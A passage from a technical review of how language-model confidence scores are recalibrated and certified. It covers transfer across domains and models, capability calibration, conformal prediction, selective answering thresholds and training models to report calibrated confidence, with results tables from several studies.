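One way to deal with a shifting scale is to discard a fixed share of the claims instead of all those beyond a fixed value. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biography claims with the lowest confidence, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. This rule needs no labels from the new domain and would fix the problem with the threshold in the example with A and B, but it does not keep the error rate constant. If only 10 of 100 answers in domain B were right, accepting the more confident half would let through at least 40 wrong answers. Conformal methods, which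 choose a threshold to meet a stated error rate, need labelled answers for this reason.

### Carrying over a recalibration

Developers can also fit a conversion from score to probability on labelled answers from one domain and apply it in another. Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested this in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* on judges, meaning models that state the probability that another model's answer is correct. The study covers 13 judges and eight domains, including mathematics, code, summaries and trivia, for a total of 1,176 combinations of judge, source domain, target domain and answering model.

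The two main conversions start from the log-odds of the stated probability s, ln [s / (1 − s)]. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant T. Platt scaling multiplies them by a constant a and adds a constant b. The table covers the 448 transfers in the main experiment, which used eight small judges.

| Conversion | Average Brier score in the target domain | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
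| None | 0.414 | – |
| Platt scaling fitted on another domain | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling fitted on another domain | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling fitted on all the other domains | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt scaling fitted on 16 target answers | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling fitted on 16 target answers | 0.243 | 9% |

The abstract compares the 34% for Platt scaling fitted elsewhere with the 9% for temperature scaling fitted on target labels. Most of that difference comes from the scaling method, since temperature scaling made only 13% of transfers worse even without target labels. This is probably because Platt scaling's constant b adapts to the accuracy in the source domain. If a judge's stated 50% corresponds to 80% accuracy there, Platt scaling can convert 50% to 80% in every domain, while temperature scaling always leaves 50% unchanged.

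Even after these improvements, the best Brier scores in the table are about 0.25, which a judge would get by assigning every answer a probability of 50%. Temperature scaling seems to have helped mainly by pulling extreme probabilities toward 50%, so the corrected probabilities may be of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones.

A correction could help stronger judges less and harm them more. Platt scaling fitted on another domain made 55% of transfers worse for four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the average Brier score from 0.232 to 0.284, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 answers from the target domain lowered the score to 0.180 and made no transfer worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only frontier model in the study, and each domain had just 40 questions, so results for individual transfers are noisy.

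Afrin and Shihab also tested whether the difference in accuracy between two domains predicts a failed transfer. The correlation between that difference and the change in Brier score was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. They give an example in which the difference in accuracy misses a failed transfer. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a 25% probability of being right and the other half 75%, and is calibrated in the source domain. In the target domain, the answers given 25% are right 75% of the time, and those given 75% are right 25% of the time. Accuracy is 50% in both domains, so the difference is zero, even though every probability in the target domain is off by 50 points.

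Unlabelled answers from the new domain cannot show whether calibration has survived the change. If every answer there has the same score, the unlabelled data would look identical whether the judge's accuracy was 25% or 75%. Any probability a method assigned would be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of the two cases. A guarantee of calibration therefore requires either labels from the new domain or an assumption about how it relates to the old one.

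A better probability score can lead to worse decisions. In one test, a system accepted an answer if the judge's probability was at least 50%, and withholding an answer carried a penalty of 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on the other domains reduced the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728. The ranking of the answers hardly changed, but many scores moved below the threshold.

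### Changing the model

A score that works for one developer's models may be useless for another's. On the biographies, Bouchard and colleagues found that length-normalised sequence probability correlated with the share of correct claims in a text at 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but at 0.03 for both Gemini models.

Results for stated confidence differ as much. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, asked three models how likely they were to answer each question correctly. They then sampled 100 responses per question and used the share that were correct as the true probability. The table gives the mean squared difference between the stated and true probabilities on five of the seven question sets. The figures in brackets show the result of always stating 50%, calculated from the paper's results for random guesses.

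| Questions | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.272 (0.191) | 0.246 (0.203) | 0.120 (0.181) |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 0.274 (0.230) | 0.467 (0.228) | 0.189 (0.218) |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.063 (0.211) | 0.098 (0.195) | 0.019 (0.223) |
| AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 0.213 (0.163) | 0.409 (0.197) | 0.058 (0.154) |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.267 (0.129) | 0.272 (0.128) | 0.107 (0.155) |

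Stated confidence from gpt-oss-20b was better than a constant 50% on every set. For the other two models, it was better only on MATH-500 and on the two sets not shown, which cover school mathematics and general exams. Someone who tested Qwen3 on MATH-500 alone would have expected its stated confidence to be useful on AIME too, but there it was far worse than a constant 50%.

Müller and colleagues also found that stated confidence worked somewhat better for the gpt-oss models than for other models on hard science questions. Reasoning before answering does not by itself explain the advantage, because Qwen3 can do it too.

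Adjusting confidence scores using labelled questions from the same set can remove much of the calibration error. Yang and colleagues used isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing curve from stated confidence to accuracy. It reduced Qwen3's error from 0.409 to 0.133 on AIME and from 0.272 to 0.135 on GPQA, though the GPQA result was still slightly worse than always stating 50% confidence.

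### Capability calibration

The true value in these experiments is the model's expected accuracy on a question, the probability that a newly sampled response will be correct:

μ(x) = Σ M(a | x) C(x, a), summed over the possible responses a,

where C is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. Yang and colleagues call a confidence capability-calibrated if it equals μ(x). Ordinary calibration, which they call response calibration, compares the confidence with the correctness of one response. Kadavath and colleagues had already trained P(IK) to predict this share in 2022, but the new paper defines it as a target for any method and measures the error for each question.

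If a model answers a question correctly in a share μ = 60% of samples, a forecast of 0.6 has a capability error of zero, but its average Brier score against single responses is 0.24. This is the floor of the Brier score, μ(1 − μ), which comes from random variation in the model's responses. For Olmo 3 7B, the floor averages 0.12 on GPQA and 0.02 on SimpleQA, calculated from the same results for random guesses. An ordinary Brier score would therefore be 0.10 higher on GPQA even if the forecasts were equally close to μ on both sets. Removing the floor makes results from different domains easier to compare.

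A simulation by Xia and colleagues illustrates how the two targets differ. They drew each question's expected accuracy, μ, at random between 0 and 1 and used it as the confidence for every answer to that question. This confidence had an ECE of about 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. They present it as a warning, because it cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. It is a perfect estimate of μ, however, and the whole Brier score comes from the term μ(1 − μ).

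Expected accuracy, μ, is the more useful target for deciding how many responses to sample. The chance that at least one of k responses is correct is 1 − (1 − μ)^k. If μ is 0.3, this is 99.7% for 16 responses, but a single trial response would be wrong 70% of the time and suggest that the model can't solve the problem. Yang and colleagues tested predictions of this chance for 64 responses from Qwen3 8B on MATH-500. The mean squared error was 0.154 for predictions based on whether one response was correct, and 0.013 for predictions from a linear classifier trained to predict μ from the model's hidden states. Response calibration is still the right test for deciding whether to trust a particular response.

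By definition, μ depends on the model, the prompt and the sampling settings. Suppose three single-token answers have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. If the most probable answer is right, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises μ from 0.60 to 0.78. If the second answer is right, μ falls from 0.30 to 0.20. These changes can cancel out over a question set, so average accuracy can stay the same while μ changes on individual questions. An estimate of μ should follow these changes. In the first case, a confidence that stayed at 0.60 would be 0.18 too low.

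### Stability tests for each claim

Developers who want to use a score in a new setting can choose among the following tests according to what they claim it measures.

| Claim | What to change | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The score is the entropy of the model's answers to this prompt | Wording and temperature | It follows the entropy estimated from a much larger sample in each setting |
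| The score is the entropy for the question, averaged over wordings | The set of paraphrases, drawn again from the same source | It stays the same apart from sampling error |
| The confidence is the probability that this answer is correct | The instruction, with the answer held fixed; then the answer, with the question held fixed | It stays the same for the same answer and is higher for right answers than for wrong ones to the same question |
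| The confidence is the model's expected accuracy on the question | Prompt, temperature and model | It matches the share of correct responses among about 100 samples in each setting |
| The score ranks answers by risk of error | Domain and model | AUROC is high within each domain as well as for the pooled answers |
| The threshold limits the error rate | Domain, answer length and model, with the threshold held fixed | The error rate among accepted answers stays below the limit, and the share of right answers accepted stays acceptable |
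| The recalibrated values are probabilities | Domain, without refitting | Calibration holds in each domain, and the Brier score beats both the raw values and a constant forecast |
| The phrase describes a given probability | The story around the same numbers | The phrase stays the same |

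## Turning a score into a stated error rate

A heuristic score that correlates with errors may lack a definition, but labelled answers can give its values a meaning. Suppose 1,000 labelled answers have semantic entropy below 0.3 nats, and 920 of them are right. A score below 0.3 then means a 92% chance of being right on similar questions. The labels also add outside information, which scores based on a model's own samples lack.

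### Recalibration

The S-shaped curve that Platt scaling uses to convert a score into a probability is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b))),

where s is the score, written so that it rises with confidence, and a and b are the constants that give the lowest log loss on the labelled answers. For isotonic regression, *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes the usual algorithm, which merges neighbouring answers whenever their labels are in the wrong order. If five answers, from least to most confident, are wrong, right, wrong, right and right, it merges the second and third and returns 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Five labels are far too few to justify a probability of 1, so isotonic regression needs more data than Platt scaling.

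Recalibrating scores with an increasing curve leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Isotonic regression can create ties but cannot reverse the order. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) concludes that recalibration changes where to put a threshold but not which score is preferable. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling changed AUROC by at most 0.003, and only because the researchers fitted separate curves to different parts of the data.

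Recalibration also can't separate answers that have the same score. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, studied stated confidence in 25 combinations of model and yes-or-no question set. The median number of distinct confidence levels was six, and the most common level typically covered 58% of the cases. Someone who wants to automate the most confident 30% of cases may therefore find no threshold that selects them. Asking for confidence to three decimals made the ranking worse in all six combinations tested.

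A low calibration error after recalibration may therefore not mean that the confidences distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), Platt scaling often cut calibration error from above 0.40 to below 0.03, largely by moving every confidence close to the average accuracy. *Pinocchio* (2026) tested an uncertainty estimator on subjects left out of its training, where it ranked answers less well. Recalibrating with about 100 labels from the new subject reduced the ECE from 0.271 to 0.050 but did not restore the ranking quality.

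### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labels to choose a cut-off for the score instead of fitting a curve. It then returns a set of answers that contains the right one at a stated rate.

Take a multiple-choice test and a target of 90%. For each of 99 held-out questions, compute how badly the right answer fits the model's prediction, for example as 1 minus the probability that the model gives it. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, give the position of the cut-off as

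k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

where n is the number of held-out questions and α is the permitted rate of misses. Here k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. For a new question, return every option whose score is no higher than the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, an option needs a probability of at least 0.15, and probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 give a set of two options.

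If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The set contains the right answer whenever that place is among the first 90, which has a probability of 90%. Ties can only raise this probability. The proof's formal assumption is exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 questions is equally likely.

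The proof holds for any heuristic score, even a poor one. Random scores also achieve 90%, but they do it by keeping each option with a probability of about 90%, which returns an average of 3.6 out of four options. A score that nearly always ranks the right option first returns about one option. With fewer than nine held-out questions, k is larger than n, and the method has to return every option.

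### Accepting or refusing a single answer

Nobody can list every possible free-text answer, and most users want only one. Developers therefore use labelled answers to set a threshold λ. The system answers if the uncertainty score is at most λ and otherwise refuses.

The easiest error rate to control is the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, because tightening the threshold can never raise it. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows how the standard guarantee depends on this property. With 99 labelled answers and a target of 5%, the standard rule picks the loosest threshold that accepts at most 0.05 × 100 − 1 = 4 wrong answers. But if the system answers only 10% of questions, the 5% target allows half of its answers to be wrong.

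Users care more about the error rate among accepted answers, and this can rise or fall as the threshold tightens. One solution is to add a safety margin. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, accepts a threshold only if

observed error rate + √(ln(2/δ) / 2m) ≤ α,

where m is the number of labelled answers that the threshold accepts and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. For m = 500 and δ = 0.1 the margin is 5.5 percentage points, so a 10% target allows at most 22 errors. The test starts with the strictest threshold and stops at the first failure, so it can't search for a lucky one.

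Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, proposed a much smaller margin. Their rule takes the loosest threshold for which

number of accepted errors + 1 ≤ α × number of accepted answers,

which allows 49 errors among 500 answers. Averaged over 500 random splits of the data, the error rate was 4.97% for one model at a 5% target and 9.87% for another at a 10% target. The paper also presented a proof that the error rate never exceeds the target on average.

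That proof is wrong. A year later, three of its authors and new colleagues constructed a case with 25 labelled answers and a 20% target in which the exact error rate is 20.8% (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*). The rule checks every threshold and keeps the loosest one that passes, so a chance run of correct answers can make it choose one that is too loose. The excess is small, but a guarantee has to hold in every case that meets its assumptions.

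Their replacement rule certifies a strict threshold on separate labelled data, then loosens it by a limited number of places. The table compares the two rules at a 20% target.

| Model and questions | Accepted, *LEC* rule | Error | Accepted, certified rule | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, CommonsenseQA | 99.96% | 16.0% | 77.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, TriviaQA | 63.8% | 20.2% | 39.0% | 10.4% |
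| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 34.7% | 19.9% | 0.4% | 12.2% |

The certified rule must reject many answers to keep its guarantee valid, especially where the model makes many errors. Learn then Test, an older method that checks thresholds with statistical tests, accepted more answers than the certified rule in 51 of 60 comparisons. Its guarantee also holds with high probability instead of only on average.

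Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, tried another repair, which accepts a threshold only if stricter thresholds also pass. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B on questions about a conversation, with a 15% target and 100 random splits.

| Rule | Error among accepted answers | Questions accepted | Splits above 15% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest threshold with an observed error of at most 15% | 16.6% | 55.8% | 67% |
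| *LEC* | 14.8% | 45.8% | 27% |
| Lin and Dong | 14.5% | 42.6% | 14% |
| Exact upper confidence bound | 12.6% | 35.4% | 3% |

As the last column shows, a guarantee that holds on average gives little assurance to someone who calibrates once. Lin and Dong claim control only on average and only as the labelled set grows without limit.

Their paper has errors that make its figures doubtful. As printed, their rule requires a margin of about 0.85 from the first accepted answer, which can contribute only 0.15, so at this target it would refuse every question unless several answers tied for the lowest uncertainty. Their medical results are also impossible. For Llama, accepting half the answers lets through 9.6 errors per 100 questions. The *LEC* rule accepts 58.7% of answers in the same order, so it must let through at least as many errors, but the paper reports only 8.6.

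### The cost of a poor score

No choice of threshold can avoid refusals if the model is wrong too often. Suppose it is wrong on a share μ of questions and the target is α. Even if every refused answer is wrong, Kotte shows that the system has to refuse at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the questions. For μ = 40% and α = 10%, this is a third. Only a score that ranks the errors perfectly can reach this minimum. If the score has no information about errors, 40% of the accepted answers are wrong at any threshold, so the system has to refuse everything. On one set of search queries, the models' average error rate was 80%, which implies refusing at least 78% of the questions. At strict targets, Kotte's most effective test certified only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target.

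A score that correlates well with errors is useful because it reduces the number of refusals, but the error rate itself comes from the labels.

### When the stated rate fails

The new questions have to resemble the labelled ones. Kotte reused thresholds on other datasets where the model's error rate exceeded the target, and they missed the target in 14 of 16 cases.

Changing the model's settings can have the same effect even if the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small models on a hard multiple-choice exam, running them at temperature 0.5 with weights compressed to four bits. With a cut-off computed under those settings, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. With cut-offs from other temperatures and levels of compression, they contained it 63.9% of the time on average. Temperature explains much of the drop. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 can reduce the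 right option's probability from 0.2 to 0.06, and a rule that keeps options with a probability of at least 0.15 then discards it. Mismatched settings had a much smaller effect on some other datasets. Using the largest cut-off from all the settings brought the rate back to the target in nearly every case, but made the sets larger.

Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee is an average over questions. If 80% of questions are easy and their sets contain the right answer 97.5% of the time, the sets for the hard questions can contain it only 60% of the time and the overall rate will still be 90%. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that an exact guarantee for each question is impossible without strong assumptions. The guarantee also averages over possible draws of the held-out questions. With 99 held-out questions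 and no tied scores, the true rate varies around 90% depending on the cut-off each draw produces, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

Errors in the labels matter too, because the guarantee is relative to the labels (*IntroConformal*, 2026). Random errors mostly lead to more refusals. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong and a grader flips 10% of the labels, the apparent error rate is 14%, so a rule with a 10% target tightens its threshold. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), flipping 10% of the labels cut the share of questions answered from 85% to 8.5%, while the error rate stayed within the target. *SCOPE* (2026) found the same pattern for models that judge other models' answers.

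These experiments do not cover a grader that is too lenient. If a grader passes half of all wrong answers, a measured error rate of 5% means a true rate of 10%, and grading more data the same way would not reveal the difference. By default, the *LEC* experiments counted an answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference was at least 0.6. Their 5% target therefore limits how often accepted answers fall below that similarity, which is not quite the same as how often they are false.

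### Training the model to report its confidence

Labels can also shape the confidence that a model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues did this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) by subtracting a Brier score from the usual reward for a correct answer. If an answer has a probability p of being correct and the model states q, the expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

The model maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer with the highest p and stating q = p, so it gains nothing by bluffing or by choosing an easy wrong answer. The paper proves this for bounded proper scoring rules, but it can fail for log loss, which is unbounded. Under log loss, an answer with p = 0.5 and a stated confidence of 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately nonsensical answer with a stated confidence of zero gets 0. Damani and colleagues report better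 calibration on both familiar and unseen tasks, with little loss of accuracy. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this reward by also using the confidence that a model expresses while it reasons.

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, trained Qwen2.5 7B toward a different target, an estimated probability of error. To get this estimate, they sampled several answers to each question, computed an entropy from how similar the answers were, and converted it to a probability with Platt scaling. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for stating a number close to that probability. The training questions were trivia and search queries, and the unseen test task was school mathematics.

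| Version | ECE, familiar | AUROC, familiar | ECE, unseen | AUROC, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, reasons about its uncertainty | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Trained with the Brier score | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Trained on recalibrated entropy | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

On mathematics, the two trained versions ranked answers equally well, but only one was calibrated. The other, trained with the Brier score, was worse calibrated than the untrained model. This conflicts with the results of Damani and colleagues, although the training differed. The Brier version rated answers it had already written and was not rewarded for answering correctly. A proper scoring rule makes the true probability the best number to state on the training questions, but it doesn't ensure that the model learns to state that probability or that what it learns carries over to other questions.

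The entropy target, like other measures of spread, misses errors that the model repeats in every sample, so training rewards the model for stating little uncertainty about them. The ECE does not reveal this weakness. The evidence that calibration carries over to unseen tasks comes from one model tested on one such task.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states, and training it leaves the model unchanged. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes with a Brier loss to predict whether a model's verdict on two competing answers was correct. For Qwen 32B, the probe's ECE was 0.03 on new examples of the correctness tasks used in training, against 0.11 for stated confidence. On JudgeBench, an unseen benchmark, the probe's ECE was 0.06 against 0.11. On RewardBench, also unseen, the probe was worse, at 0.11 against 0.03. The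 judges were more accurate on RewardBench, so the probe's cautious estimates were too low, while stated confidence, which is usually too high, was close to their actual accuracy.

### Whose probability is it?

A recalibrated score estimates Pr(C = 1 | S = s), the share of right answers among those with score s in the labelled population. This is a defined quantity, and new labels from the same population can show that an estimate of it is wrong. But it depends on the score as well as the answer. Suppose half of 100 answers are right. One score gives them all 50%, while another gives 90% to one half and 10% to the other half, and both are calibrated. The same answer can then have a 50% probability of being right under one score and 90% under the other, without either being a mistake. Recalibrating semantic entropy with labels therefore estimates how often answers with that entropy are right,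 not a chance of being correct that is independent of the score.

The error rate for a threshold is even less reliable as an estimate for a single answer. When 10% of accepted answers are wrong, some of them may have a 1% chance of being wrong and others a 40% chance.

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, first define the quantity they want to estimate, which is the probability that a model's final answer will be correct, given the question and the text written so far. This probability is over the tokens the model has yet to sample, so it is defined for a single question, and one can check an estimate of it by sampling many continuations. They prove that a probe trained with log loss at every token recovers this probability if the probe is flexible enough to represent it. On hard mathematics problems, where Phi-3 was right 16% of the time, stopping the least promising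 90% of attempts raised accuracy on the rest to 64%, compared with 34% for the baselines. This is evidence that the probe ranks attempts well, but it does not test whether the probe's values match the true probabilities.

Once the answer is complete, no tokens remain to be sampled, so a probability such as 70% must again refer to a group of cases. Recalibration explicitly defines that group as the labelled answers with the same score.
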